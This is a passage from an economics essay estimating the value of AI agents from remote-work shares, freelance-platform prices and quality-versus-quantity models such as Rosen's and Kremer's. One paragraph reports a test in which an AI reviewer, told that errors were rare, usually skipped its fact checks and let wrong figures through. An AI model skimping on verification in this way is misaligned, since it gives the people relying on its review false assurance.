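The 26 percent of days worked remotely and the estimated quarter of jobs that are offshorable are similar only by coincidence. Many of the remote days belong to people who spend the rest of the week in an office, and the offshorable jobs include factory work.

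Dingel and Neiman estimate that 37 percent of jobs could be done entirely at home, but 12 percent of full-time employees work that way. The gap is partly due to Dingel and Neiman's generous standard for what can be done at home, and partly due to employers' choices, since Barrero and colleagues find that employees want more fully remote jobs than employers offer.

The amount of remote work people do can also badly understate how much is possible, as it did in 2019. Steven Davis (2024), in *Work from home, AI, and the labor market*, puts the share of days worked at home at 0.6 percent in 1975 and 7.2 percent in 2019. The share then passed 50 percent in the spring of 2020, although jobs had changed little in those few months. Davis argues that broadband, video calls and shared online files were already good enough for remote work, but it took a pandemic to make people try them.

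### From remote work to agent work

If a person can do a job through a computer, nothing physical stops an agent from doing it. But "remote" describes where the worker sits, and a remote worker may bring a good deal to the job that doesn't come through the computer.

Some of this is tacit knowledge, the things people know about their work but have never written down. A hybrid employee who prepares a budget at home on Friday may depend on something she overheard in the office on Tuesday. The survey counts Friday as a remote day, but an agent given Friday's files would not have what she overheard.

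Jobs that can be done remotely can also depend on relationships. O*NET rates the importance of each activity to an occupation on a scale of 0 to 100. For bookkeeping clerks, working with computers scores 97, but building and maintaining relationships still scores 74. For financial analysts, whom Blinder considered offshorable under any reasonable definition, relationships score 84, the same as for sales managers, whom he put near the bottom of his scale. An analyst can keep up relationships by phone, so they don't tie the job to a place. None of these indices was designed to measure whether colleagues would trust an agent in the same way.

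Davis also discusses legal responsibility, giving the example of a bank that uses AI to predict which borrowers will default. Even if the predictions are more accurate than a loan officer's, they may expose the bank to discrimination lawsuits. If an AI system misdiagnoses a patient, it is unclear whether the doctor, the developer or the insurer that required its use is liable. Models have improved a lot since Davis wrote in 2024, but that doesn't settle who is liable for their mistakes. A lawyer who works remotely is still responsible for her advice. If she has to review and sign whatever an agent drafts, her time becomes part of the agent's delegation cost.

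Work that can be done remotely is not necessarily simple. Blinder and Krueger found that routine work was no more offshorable than other work. Blinder gives the example of a scientist at a drug company, whose job could move abroad but would be hard to reduce to rules. This used to be a strong reason to treat offshoring and automation separately. It is a weaker reason now that language models do plenty of work that nobody could reduce to rules. But estimates of the share of work that can be done remotely still include both data entry and drug research, and agents may be ready for one well before the other.

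This evidence suggests that the share of remote jobs overstates what agents can do, but it may also understate it, because Barnett's figures imply that many remote tasks are part of jobs that are not remote. A nurse has to be at the bedside, for example, but she also writes notes and orders supplies. Blinder treated health care as mostly impossible to offshore, but noted that hospitals had already sent some medical transcription and insurance claims abroad.

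In 2008, Blinder and Krueger asked people whose jobs involved face-to-face work how much of that work they could do without being present. Of all workers surveyed, 3.4 percent said all of it, 12.6 percent said most of it and 28.2 percent said a little. These figures give a rough idea of how much face-to-face work can be done remotely. Video calls were not yet routine, and many people expected the quality of the work to suffer.

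An agent that takes over part of a job is worth less than it may seem if the employer can't use the time saved. If an agent saves each of ten nurses an hour a day, the hospital can care for more patients or manage with fewer nurses. But a hospital with only one night nurse still needs that nurse, even if the agent saves an hour of the shift.

### The wages within reach

Pay matters more than the number of jobs when estimating the value of agents. The ideal estimate would multiply each occupation's wage bill by the share of working time spent on tasks that can be done remotely, then add up the results. Suppose a hospital employs 100 bookkeepers at $50,000 a year, whose work can all be done remotely, and 100 nurses at $90,000, who can do only their record-keeping remotely and spend a fifth of their time on it. Half of the jobs can be done entirely remotely, but the bookkeepers earn $5 million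 of the $14 million wage bill, or 36 percent. Adding a fifth of the nurses' pay raises the total for remote work to $6.8 million, or 49 percent.

Dingel and Neiman's method in effect treats each occupation as either fully remote or not remote at all, so it counts bookkeepers' work but leaves out the time nurses spend on records. Barnett's labels for individual tasks could help include such work, but his estimate that 34 percent of tasks can be done remotely gives every task equal weight, regardless of how long it takes or what it pays.

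The best available figure is therefore the 46 percent of wages, which comes to about $8.3 trillion of the $18 trillion that Mechanize gave for American workers' yearly earnings. If we counted only the 12 percent of employees who are already fully remote, and assumed they earned average pay, the total would be about $2.2 trillion. Both are more sensible starting points than the full $18 trillion because they exclude jobs that can't be done remotely, such as roofing. The $8.3 trillion is a reasonable ceiling on the pay of people who could do their whole job on a computer, but not on the pay for all computer work, because jobs such as nursing also include some, such as record-keeping.

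Even if this number were exact, it would measure only what employers pay in wages. As with the freelance bookkeepers, employers could save at most that amount on the work they already buy, but their total gains from agents could be larger.

The bookkeeping example held the rest of the economy fixed, which is reasonable for one occupation. But if agents could do the work of a third of the labour force, wages and prices would change everywhere, including for the work that agents can't do. Barnett's model of GDP allows for some of this. With the same 34 percent, the economy in the model either doubles or grows more than tenfold, depending on how easily remote work can replace other work.

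## Prices and volumes in freelance and remote-work markets

American jobs that people could do entirely on a computer pay trillions of dollars a year, while Upwork and Fiverr together handle about $5 billion. Spending on offshoring falls between the two. The argument that firms buy little remote labour therefore looks much stronger when it is based on freelance platforms than when it is based on offshoring.

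### How much firms buy

Upwork (2026) reported gross services volume (everything clients pay through the platform) of $4.03 billion for 2025, including $1.02 billion in the fourth quarter. Volume has slipped since then. Upwork (2026) reported $1.95 billion for the first half of 2026 and $914 million for the third quarter, bringing the total for the 12 months to September 2026 to $3.89 billion.

Fiverr had 3.3 million active buyers in the year to September 2025, who spent an average of $330 each, according to Benzinga's *Fiverr Sees Growth In Buyer Spend Fueled By AI Investments* (2025). That comes to about $1.09 billion. Fiverr (2026) reported revenue of $430.9 million for 2025, and it keeps 27.6 percent of what buyers spend on its marketplace. Dividing that revenue by 27.6 percent gives $1.56 billion, which overstates marketplace sales because some of the revenue comes from outside the marketplace.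 In the third quarter of 2025, the marketplace brought in $73.6 million of Fiverr's $107.9 million in revenue.

The usual figures for offshoring come from trade bodies. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, put the country's exports of IT and business services at about $224 billion in the year to March 2025. Its Philippine counterpart, IBPAP, put outsourcing revenue at about $38 billion in 2024.

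The $8.3 trillion estimate of American wages in jobs that people could do at home is too high. It was 46 percent of $18 trillion, Mechanize's figure for all workers' earnings. The national accounts show wages and salaries of only about $12.4 trillion in 2024, and 46 percent of that is $5.7 trillion.

| Market | Period | Total | Compared with the two platforms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiverr | Year to September 2025 | $1.1 billion | 0.2 times |
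| Upwork | Year to September 2026 | $3.9 billion | 0.8 times |
| Philippine outsourcing | 2024 | $38 billion | 8 times |
| Indian IT and business-service exports | Year to March 2025 | $224 billion | 45 times |
| Pay in US jobs that people could do at home | 2024 | $5.7 trillion | 1,100 times |

These totals measure different things. The platform figures leave out other platforms, as well as work that clients and freelancers arrange directly after meeting online. The Indian and Philippine figures are company revenues, so they cover office rent, managers and profit as well as the pay of the people doing the work. They also include work that multinationals buy from their own offices abroad, at prices the companies set internally. The American figure counts employees' wages but not their benefits or the earnings of the self-employed.

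Dollar totals also understate how much cheap labour there is. The two Asian industries employ about 7.6 million people, some of them serving customers at home. If 37 percent of American jobs can be done from home, that is nearly 60 million jobs. The two industries are therefore about an eighth the size of remote-capable American employment measured in people, but only about a twentieth measured in dollars. Cunningham's old premise that firms send only a small share of activity overseas holds up better in dollars than in people.

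Upwork and Fiverr sell rather different things. The average Upwork client spent $5,418 in the year to September 2026, about 16 times as much as the average Fiverr buyer a year earlier. Both amounts are far below a salary. Upwork cites a forecast, from a study it commissioned, that the market for "flexible digital knowledge work" will reach $1.3 trillion in 2028. Upwork's 2025 volume was 0.3 percent of that.

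### How many people are selling

A shortage of freelancers can't explain the small volumes. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany estimated in 2021 that platforms had about 160 million registered workers. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) used a broader definition of online gig work and estimated that between 154 million and 435 million people do it.

Most workers registered on online freelance platforms have never earned money there. Stanton and Thomas cite the Online Labour Index team's estimate that 9.6 percent of registered workers, or roughly 15 million people, had ever done so. A World Bank study found a similar share for 2013. On the platform that Stanton and Thomas studied, about 16,600 people applied for 5,600 hourly jobs in an average month, and clients hired 1,100 people.

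Four out of five job posts on that platform ended without a hire, even though the average post attracted 26 applications. Clients apparently wanted work done but rejected the offers they received. Some may have found the price too high and others may not have trusted any of the applicants, but we can't tell these reasons apart from the volumes alone.

### What the same work costs in different countries

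Brinatti, Cravino and colleagues (2023), in *The International Price of Remote Work*, used data from a large job platform to test whether remote work has a single global price. Workers from richer places charged more, even though people around the world compete for the same remote jobs on the platform.

Remote wages differ widely between countries. Brinatti and colleagues found that a worker's country accounts for almost a third of the variance in remote wages, and the rest is variation among people in the same country. Cavallo (2022), one of the economists on the project, notes that remote wages are still more equal across countries than local wages are.

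Workers' wage histories suggest that online rates vary with national income partly because local labour market conditions affect what people charge. A designer in Toronto who could earn $40 an hour locally has little reason to accept $12 online, but that rate may be attractive to a designer in Dhaka. Differences in workers' observable characteristics, occupation and employer location do not account for the link with national income, though the data can't rule out differences that only a client would notice, such as how well someone handles a vague brief.

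Stanton and Thomas's data suggest two reasons why clients hire the Canadian even though she won't cut her price. Clients don't regard applicants as interchangeable, and the average client considers only about 18 of them before deciding, usually the ones who applied first. A cheaper and equally good applicant who applies fortieth may never be considered.

In Stanton and Thomas's data, when a worker's currency rises by 10 percent against the dollar, her dollar bid rises by less than 1 percent, so her online pay falls by about 9 percent in her own currency. Cavallo also finds that swings in the dollar strongly affect the local-currency earnings of remote workers outside the United States. Local conditions therefore help set long-run pay differences between countries, while competition on the platform stops workers from passing on much of a sudden change in exchange rates.

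An AI agent has no local labour market. Its provider spends mostly on computing, which costs about the same whether the customer is in Ohio or Kenya, so the agent competes with human workers at several price levels at once. As in Fogel's comparison of railroads with wagons and boats, the agent should be compared with the cheapest alternative the client would accept, which may not be the cheapest one listed.

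### Why the price differs from what the work is worth

The price is normally below a well-informed client's willingness to pay, and several features of these markets affect how far below.

*Buyers' market power* can push prices down a lot. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) studied Amazon Mechanical Turk, where requesters post tiny tasks, such as labelling a photo, at prices they set. They used natural variation in pay and experiments that randomized it to measure how much more labour a requester attracts by paying more. The elasticity was only around 0.1, so a requester who raised pay by 10 percent would get about 1 percent more work.

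Economists call this kind of power monopsony. In theory, a requester who used it to maximize profit would pay a fraction e/(1 + e) of what an extra task is worth, where e is the elasticity of labour supply. With e at 0.1, that is 9 percent, so labelling worth $10 could sell for 91 cents. Many requesters surely pay more, out of fairness or to keep a good reputation. But because pay can fall so far below what the work is worth, very low pay on Mechanical Turk is poor evidence that the work has little value.

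The upper bound on what buyers gain from agents also fails under monopsony. A buyer with market power may turn down hours of work that are worth more than the going price, because attracting more workers would mean raising pay on every task. If she could buy unlimited agent work at a flat price, she would no longer have that reason to limit how much she buys.

Mechanical Turk is a special case, though. Stanton and Thomas cite an estimate that people on sites like Upwork outnumber those on microtask and contest sites by more than six to one. Workers on sites like Upwork usually propose their own rates and have some pricing power.

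*The wish to work from home* can also hold down pay for remote work. In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, Mas and Pallais (2017) offered call-centre applicants a choice of work arrangements at different rates of pay. The average applicant would give up 8 percent of wages to work from home. In *Home Sweet Home*, Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) put the figure at about 25 percent for American technology workers choosing between real jobs.

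Suppose a company would pay up to $110,000 for an analyst and has to pay $100,000 for one who comes to the office. Someone who values working from home at 8 percent of pay would do the job remotely for $92,000, and someone who values it at 25 percent would do it for $75,000. If the work is just as good, it is still worth $110,000 to the company. The salary is lower because the analyst also gets to work from home, which costs the company little and is of no benefit to an AI agent.

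Employers may not get this discount in practice. Cullen and colleagues found that remote technology jobs didn't pay less than similar office jobs, contrary to their expectation. This is puzzling, because workers' choices showed a strong preference for remote jobs. The 25 percent therefore measures the pay cut workers would accept, and shouldn't be added to remote salaries to estimate the value of the work.

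In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) argues that clients hire too few newcomers because the first client takes a risk, while the resulting review mostly helps later clients. She hired 952 randomly chosen applicants for data-entry work on an online marketplace, left them public evaluations and compared their later careers with those of applicants she hadn't chosen. The workers she hired later got more work and earned more, and detailed evaluations helped more than brief ones.

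A newcomer who turns out to be good is therefore paid less than the work is worth, sometimes much less. Clients generally don't pay more than the work is worth, but the main exception is a bad newcomer, who can be overpriced however low the rate because the client finds out too late. The barrier also shelters established freelancers from competition, so they can charge closer to the most that clients would pay. Many applicants face this barrier, since 43 percent of those on an average post in Stanton and Thomas's data had no feedback. Stanton and Thomas also estimate that the lowest rate a worker would accept rises by about 20 percent between the first and fifth hire, probably because a worker with a record can get other jobs online.

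A new agent faces the same suspicion but has to overcome it only once per version because, as Patel noted, its provider can copy an agent that has proved itself.

*Platform fees* raise what the client pays and lower what the freelancer receives. Upwork's revenue was 19.6 percent of its volume in 2025, although not all of that revenue is commission, and Fiverr keeps 27.6 percent. On a $100 Fiverr job, the freelancer gets about $72 and Fiverr gets about $28. If the client uses an agent instead, the client avoids paying $100 and the freelancer loses about $72 in income. If the freelancer's time is worth $60 in its next best use, the net loss to the freelancer is about $12.

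Who bears a fee like this depends on how clients and workers respond. Stanton and Thomas simulated an extra 10 percent tax on clients. The prices clients faced rose by almost 9 percent, while the amount workers asked for, net of the tax, barely changed. Workers were still worse off, because clients filled about a quarter fewer of the jobs they posted and, over time, experienced clients posted 67 percent fewer jobs. Fees thus bring the price closer to the most each remaining client would pay, partly by driving away clients for whom the work was barely worth buying.

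### A direct estimate of buyers' gain

None of this measures the gap between price and willingness to pay. Stanton and Thomas come closest. They used records of 170,556 hourly job posts from January 2008 to June 2010, with 67,566 buyers and more than 4.4 million applications from about 193,000 workers. The records show every applicant and bid for each post, and whom the buyer hired, if anyone.

Their model begins with the buyer's choice. She looks at some of the applicants and either picks one or gives up. The probability that she hires applicant j is

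exp(v_j − α · ln w_j) / [1 + Σ exp(v_i − α · ln w_i)]

Here w_j is the applicant's hourly bid, v_j summarizes how attractive the applicant's profile is, and α measures how much the buyer dislikes paying more. The sum runs over all the applicants the buyer considers, and the 1 stands for hiring nobody on the platform. The model includes three types of buyer with different tastes, and lets those tastes change after a first hire.

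Estimating α is the hard part because good freelancers charge more, and buyers can see signs of quality that aren't in the data. A simple comparison would therefore make it look as if buyers hardly mind high prices. To avoid this, Stanton and Thomas looked for changes in bids that had nothing to do with quality. They used exchange rates and the number of people applying for similar jobs that week, since freelancers who see strong competition elsewhere bid lower on the current job.

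They found that buyers are very sensitive to price. If one applicant raises her bid by 1 percent, her chance of being hired falls by 4.84 percent. If all applicants raise their bids by 1 percent, the chance that the job gets filled falls by 3.61 percent. The second number is smaller because a buyer can't avoid a general increase by choosing someone else.

Nobody observes the freelancers' costs, but they can be estimated from bids by assuming that each freelancer sets the bid that is best for her. She then adds a markup to her costs, which is smaller the more easily a higher bid would lose her the job. The formula puts her bid at 1/(1 − 1/4.84), or about 1.26, times her costs. With differences between buyers and the order of applications included, the average ratio for hired workers is 1.28. Their costs, which include what their time is worth elsewhere, average $7.08 an hour, and they earn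 $1.97 on top.

Buyers' surplus, measured against hiring nobody on the platform, then follows from the choices they made. It averaged $2.27 an hour. Adding the platform's fee of 10 percent gives a rough breakdown of what an hour of work was worth to the average buyer:

| Part of the value of an hour | Amount |
|---|---|
| Worker's costs | $7.08 |
| Worker's surplus | $1.97 |
| Platform fee | $0.91 |
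| *Price the buyer pays* | *$9.96* |
| Buyer's surplus | $2.27 |
| *Buyer's willingness to pay* | *$12.23* |

Stanton and Thomas give the fee as $1.14, but that is based on the average bid of $11.43, and hired workers charged less. They leave the fee out of their total surplus of $4.24 an hour because they don't know what it costs to run the platform. Buyers get 54 percent of that surplus and workers get 46 percent. If running the platform cost nothing, the split would be 44 percent for buyers, 38 percent for workers and 18 percent for the platform.

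On these figures, the price understates what the work is worth to the average hiring buyer by a bit less than a fifth. The gap is modest because demand is highly elastic, and buyers who stop hiring so readily when prices rise can't be gaining very much. The estimated gap of $2.27 an hour falls between the $1.38 given by the rule of thumb that Crafts cites for new products and the $3.82 given by a demand curve with a constant elasticity of 3.61.

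The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 73 cents, so anything from about $0.85 to $3.70 would be consistent with the data. If buyers considered every applicant, their surplus would be $2.89 and workers' would be $1.53. The data are also more than 15 years old, cover only hourly jobs and come from a time when the platform didn't recommend applicants. To check the model, Stanton and Thomas surveyed 113 freelancers in 2023 about their markups over the least they would have accepted or could have earned elsewhere. The reported markups were mostly similar to those in the model, which supports the estimates for workers, but there is no comparable check for buyers.

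### What the estimate implies for agents

Search costs offset about two-thirds of what buyers gain from hiring. A buyer spends about $1.21 worth of time and effort considering each applicant, or $22 per job post. Because most posts end without a hire, search costs about $107 per successful hire, compared with a surplus of $164 before search costs. Over the 30 months, buyers gained $5.71 million from the people they hired and spent $3.74 million worth of effort searching, which left $1.97 million. A buyer who could return to an AI agent that had already done good work might save most of that effort, a benefit that a comparison of hourly prices leaves out.

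If buyers still gain 23 cents for each dollar they spend, Upwork's clients gain about $900 million a year, or roughly $300 million after search costs. This is the value of being able to hire human freelancers at today's prices. It excludes the additional gain agents would bring by lowering those prices. An equally good agent that cost nothing would save the same clients at least the $3.9 billion a year they now pay.

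The high elasticity suggests that the additional gain could be much larger than the saving on existing work. But 3.61 is not a sensible value to use in the formulas for a tenfold fall in price, because it would imply that clients buy about 4,000 times as many hours. The elasticity describes how price affects how often buyers fill jobs they have already posted, and they were filling a fifth of them. Even if every post led to a hire, the number of hires would rise only fivefold. A constant elasticity of 3.61 would reach that limit after a price cut of 36 percent, and any further growth would have to come from longer jobs or new posts.

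The number of new job posts does respond to price. Experienced buyers who had faced bids 1 percent higher in the past posted about 2 percent fewer jobs. But when prices rise on one platform, some of the work that leaves it goes to another platform or is done by the buyers themselves, so demand for remote work as a whole is probably less elastic than demand for hires on a single platform. Little of the work seems to go to local workers. Stanton and Thomas cite a survey in which only 15 percent of buyers would have hired locally if the platform hadn't existed, and they found no sign that clients moved work online when American states raised their minimum wages.

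The average hired freelancer could cut her rate by about a fifth and still find the job worth taking. If an AI provider undercuts today's freelance price by 10 percent, many freelancers may therefore be able to match it.

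## Whether more cheap work can replace better work

All of these are prices for an hour of work, but the amount of work done in an hour varies. In the cotton mills of the early twentieth century, one New England worker did as much as nearly six workers in Greece, Japan, India or China, on the same equipment. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) takes this comparison from the economic historian Gregory Clark. If the slower workers had offered to work for a fifth of the New England wage, a mill owner would have been right to refuse, because their output would still have cost more. But someone who looked only at hourly wages might have concluded from the refusal that the mill had no use for more labour.

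The argument from low demand has the same weakness. Firms may spend little on $10-an-hour freelancers because extra labour adds little, in which case even an excellent agent is worth little. But if they spend little because mediocre labour adds little, an excellent agent could still be worth a lot. Cunningham came to doubt his own argument for this reason. The value of an average agent depends on whether buyers can make up for low quality with more workers, more attempts or more checking.

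### Rosen's superstars

In *The Economics of Superstars*, Sherwin Rosen (1981) asked why a few performers earn enormous sums while others who are nearly as good earn little. He observed that listeners don't accept a series of mediocre singers as a replacement for one outstanding singer. He also observed that a performer can reach a much larger audience with little extra effort, especially through records and television, so the best can serve most of the market.

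In his formal model, n hours of work of quality z give the buyer n · z units of service. Each hour also takes some of the buyer's own time, worth t. If the seller charges p(z) an hour, a unit of service costs the buyer [p(z) + t] / z in total. Buyers go wherever this full cost is lowest, so every seller who finds work must offer the same full cost, u. The price of an hour is therefore

p(z) = u · z − t

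For freelance work, t is the delegation cost. Suppose u is $1 and t is $20. A bookkeeper of quality 60 can charge $40 an hour, while one of quality 30 can charge only $10. At those rates, both cost the client $1 per unit of service, including delegation. A bookkeeper of quality 20 can't charge anything.

Suppose the buyer also has an unlimited supply of free agents of quality 30, each of which takes up as much of the buyer's time as a person does. A unit of service then costs $20/30, or 67 cents, so free labour cuts the buyer's cost by only a third. Free agents of quality 60 would cut it by two-thirds.

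Under this formula, unlike in Rosen's remark about singers, two hours of quality 30 can replace one hour of quality 60 if the buyer puts in twice the time. Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, points out that Rosen's model doesn't need imperfect substitution to explain why the best performers earn disproportionately more. They earn more in it because they sell more. When Perri adds imperfect substitution, the rate of pay itself rises faster and faster with talent. Under Rosen's formula, average agents become useful once they need little of the buyer's time, but no number of them will be enough if the work is like singing.

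Rosen's point about audiences applies either way. A provider can run as many copies of its best agent as its computers allow, so buyers have reason to choose an average agent only if it is much cheaper.

### Kremer's O-ring

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the rubber seals known as O-rings, failed in the cold. Kremer built a model of production in which, similarly, one bad step can ruin the whole product. A product takes n tasks. The skill of the worker on task i is q_i, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's contribution on average. Expected output is

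k^a · (q_1 · q_2 · … · q_n) · n · B

Here k is the amount of capital, a measures how strongly output depends on it, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone performs perfectly.

In Kremer's model, the skills multiply. If each of ten steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole product succeeds only 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent and that a firm can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. Because the model assumes that quantity can't replace quality, it can't prove this and only shows what follows where it is true.

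Small differences in skill therefore bring large differences in pay. Without capital, a worker's wage in the model is q^n · B. In a ten-step process, someone who succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time earns 2.6 times as much as someone who succeeds 90 percent of the time. Careful workers also tend to work together, because a firm with careful staff has the most to lose from a careless recruit.

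Suppose a ten-step product sells for $10,000 if every step goes right and is worthless otherwise. If a firm's workers each get their step right 99 percent of the time, replacing one of them with an AI agent that costs nothing but is only 90 percent reliable would lower the chance of success from 90 to 82 percent. That would reduce expected revenue by $822 per product, so the firm would lose money unless the worker costs more than that. If the other nine workers were only 90 percent reliable, the same replacement would reduce expected revenue by just $349. Firms with low standards are therefore likely to be the first to use average agents.

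Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argues that most jobs are of this kind. For example, nobody wants a drummer who keeps the beat only most of the time. But an agent that does one step well can also improve the others by giving the worker more time for them. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), this makes good performance on the remaining tasks more valuable, so the worker's income can rise. Gains are much larger when an agent improves at every step. If it does all ten steps and improves from 90 to 99 percent on each, output rises 2.6-fold, while the same improvement on one step adds 10 percent. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, likewise find that gains in AI quality have non-linear effects on productivity when AI carries out several adjacent steps.

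### Do skilled freelancers charge much more?

Both models predict that pay rises steeply with skill. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) studied 49,610 workers on Upwork. Posted hourly rates had a standard deviation of $46 across workers, while the rates a typical worker earned varied over time by only $8. So the platform has no single hourly rate, and workers keep roughly the same place in the pay ranking for years.

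That spread covers work from data entry to law, so it doesn't show how much more a good bookkeeper charges than a poor one. Price is also an uncertain guide to skill. Siddiq and Zhang split workers in half by price, then again by how much their credentials, self-description and reputation raised their predicted number of contracts. The correlation between the two groupings was only 0.07. Counting contracts may understate some workers' skill, because an expert with one long contract looks weaker than a beginner with ten tiny ones.

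Before ChatGPT, higher-priced workers received more contracts than lower-priced ones, but this gap has since shrunk in the categories most exposed to AI. Siddiq and Zhang also cite a study by Kokkodis and Ransbotham in which clients first hired cheap workers with weak reputations, then moved to more reputable ones after jobs went badly.

Kremer notes that secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at local banks. In his model, this is because their mistakes cost the firm more, but rich firms may also share more of their profits with staff.

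### Catching mistakes along the way

In a second version of Kremer's model, workers can spot a mistake before anyone builds on it. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. The best workers belong at the end in this version, because a mistake there destroys more finished work. By the same logic, a firm might give average agents the early steps and people the last ones.

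Catching mistakes early can make up for a large lack of skill. If nobody checks until the end, an agent that is 90 percent reliable on each of ten steps must carry out about 29 steps, on average, for every good product. If each step is checked and the agent starts over as soon as it makes a mistake, it needs about 19. If it repeats only the failed step, it needs about 11, which is also what a 99 percent reliable agent needs when its work is checked only at the end. These figures assume that the checks are free and catch every mistake.

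### Trying the agent first

When checking has a cost, a buyer can work out whether an attempt is worthwhile. Let c be the cost of the attempt, v the cost of checking the result, s the chance that the buyer accepts it, and p_h the price of having a person do the job. Trying the agent first and paying a person if it fails costs, on average,

c + v + (1 − s) · p_h

Going straight to the person costs p_h. Trying the agent first is cheaper if

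c + v < s · p_h

Say a café chain wants a spreadsheet that forecasts staffing, and a freelancer would build it for $200. An agent's attempt costs $5, the manager spends $25 worth of time checking it, and she accepts 30 percent of such attempts. Trying the agent first costs $30 and saves an average of $60 in freelancer fees, so the attempt is worth making and her average total cost is $170. If she accepted fewer than 15 percent of attempts, or if checking cost more than $55, hiring the freelancer immediately would be cheaper.

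That $170 is the *quality-adjusted price* of the agent's work, meaning the price of work that meets a fixed standard, including checking and repair. This is the figure to compare with the freelancer's $200, rather than the $5.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks professionals had taken from their own work. An expert's time cost an average of $361 per task and reviewing a model's output cost $86, so using a model saved money only if the expert accepted at least 24 percent of its work. GPT-4o's output beat the human version 12.5 percent of the time, so trying it first raised the average cost to about $400. GPT-5's did so 39 percent of the time, which lowered the average cost to about $307. Nearly all of that $307 was pay for people, since running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task.

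The result depends heavily on the standard for acceptable work. Patwardhan and colleagues counted the model's work as a failure unless graders preferred it to the expert's. Other experts rated only about 29 percent of GPT-5's losing entries as bad or catastrophic. A buyer who accepted the rest would pay roughly $150 per task instead of $307.

Repairing a draft can also take less time than starting again. Lijo (2026) calculates the limits for the same tasks in *Counting the Bandages*. GPT-5 makes the expert 1.12 times as fast if every rejected draft means redoing the whole job, and 3.56 times as fast if fixing a draft takes no time. However good the model becomes, the speedup can't exceed 3.56 unless the expert spends less time on review.

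### Mistakes that the check misses

The rule assumes that everything the buyer accepts is good. Let e be the chance that the buyer accepts work with a hidden mistake, and d the damage it does. If a person would make no such mistakes, trying the agent is worthwhile only if

c + v + e · d < s · p_h

The café manager gains $30 on average by trying the agent. If three attempts in a hundred end in an unnoticed mistake that costs $1,000, the average gain falls to zero.

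Lijo makes a similar calculation for an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5 percent of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and no training in its use took 30.9 minutes, but only 70.6 percent were right. Using the model saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 49 minutes.

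Buyers may also check too little because they think the work is better than it is. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs for wrong figures. The reviewer caught every error when it knew that 30 percent of the drafts contained one. When Lijo told it that only 3 percent did, it usually looked nothing up, and 22.5 percent of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. People may behave differently, but they too have little reason to check work they believe is sound.

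Cheap work plus a good check can also cost more than good work alone. In another of Lijo's tests, a small Claude model wrote briefs and a stronger one reviewed them. This cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the briefs alone. No errors got through either way, and the small model had made none for the reviewer to catch.

### Why a tenth attempt is worth less than the first

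If one attempt is worthwhile, and each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before, a buyer should keep trying until one succeeds. The average cost of an accepted result is then (c + v)/s, or $100 for the café's spreadsheet. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure to compare language models, dividing the cost of one attempt by its chance of giving a correct answer. It does this separately for each problem, which matters because the cost is infinite for a problem the model can never solve. It then compares this cost with that of hiring an expert.

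The café manager doesn't know in advance which kind of problem she has. Suppose the agent can never do 60 percent of such jobs, and succeeds three times out of four on the other 40 percent. Its overall success rate on a first attempt is still 30 percent. But a failure is now a sign that the job is probably one of the impossible ones:

| Attempt | Chance of success if attempts are independent | Worth to the buyer | Chance of success if failures cluster | Worth to the buyer |
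|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | $60 | 30% | $60 |
| Second, after one failure | 30% | $60 | 11% | $21 |
| Third, after two failures | 30% | $60 | 3% | $6 |

Each attempt costs $30, including checking, so she should try once and then call the freelancer. Cheaper agents would barely change this, because $25 of the $30 is her own time. If a program could check the spreadsheet for $1, a second and even a third attempt would be worth at least about what they cost. But the agent would still complete no more than 40 percent of the jobs, however many times she tried.

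Real agents fall between the two cases. *AOI* (2026) reports how often an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud computing systems succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts. The rate was 31.4 percent for one attempt, 51.2 percent for two, 58.1 percent for three and 66.3 percent for five. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for two, three and five would have been 53, 68 and 85 percent. The second attempt was almost as likely to succeed on a job the first had failed as the first was on a new job, but the third succeeded on only about 14 percent of the jobs that the first two had failed.

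*Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, shows clustering more directly. In one setting, a Claude Opus model tried each of 25 tasks eight times, passing six tasks every time and eight tasks never. If every attempt had been a coin toss, fewer than one task in a hundred would have fallen into either group. A Gemini model passed no task all eight times, but it passed 19 at least once, compared with 17 for Opus. A bank would therefore get slightly more done by giving Gemini eight tries if it could recognize a correct result at no cost, but would prefer Opus if it had to rely on whatever came back.

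Some of this clustering comes from how people run agents. An agent that tries again usually still has the record of its failed attempt and may repeat the same mistake. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) shows mathematically that clearing this record first reduces the number of attempts needed. A buyer can also improve the odds by explaining what went wrong, as Patwardhan and colleagues note when discussing their cost formula. The formula treats attempts as independent and gives a cost of $222 per task for using GPT-5 until it succeeds, compared with $307 for a single try. If failures cluster and the expert gives no useful feedback, that saving could disappear.

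Hiring several freelancers probably avoids some of the problem because they have different training and habits, while using ten copies of one agent is more like asking the same person ten times.

### Where quantity can replace quality

Whether more cheap work can replace better work depends more on how easily the buyer can recognize a good result and how much a failed attempt costs than on how difficult the work is.

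| Kind of work | Example | Can quantity replace quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate small pieces | Typing up scanned forms | Yes, if a slow worker is as accurate as a fast one |
| Results that a program can test | Code with thorough tests | Yes, until the remaining failures are ones the agent always makes |
| Results that a buyer can judge at a glance | Logos | Partly, if the agent sometimes produces an excellent one |
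| Long chains with hidden mistakes | A company's tax return | Only with reliable checks along the way |
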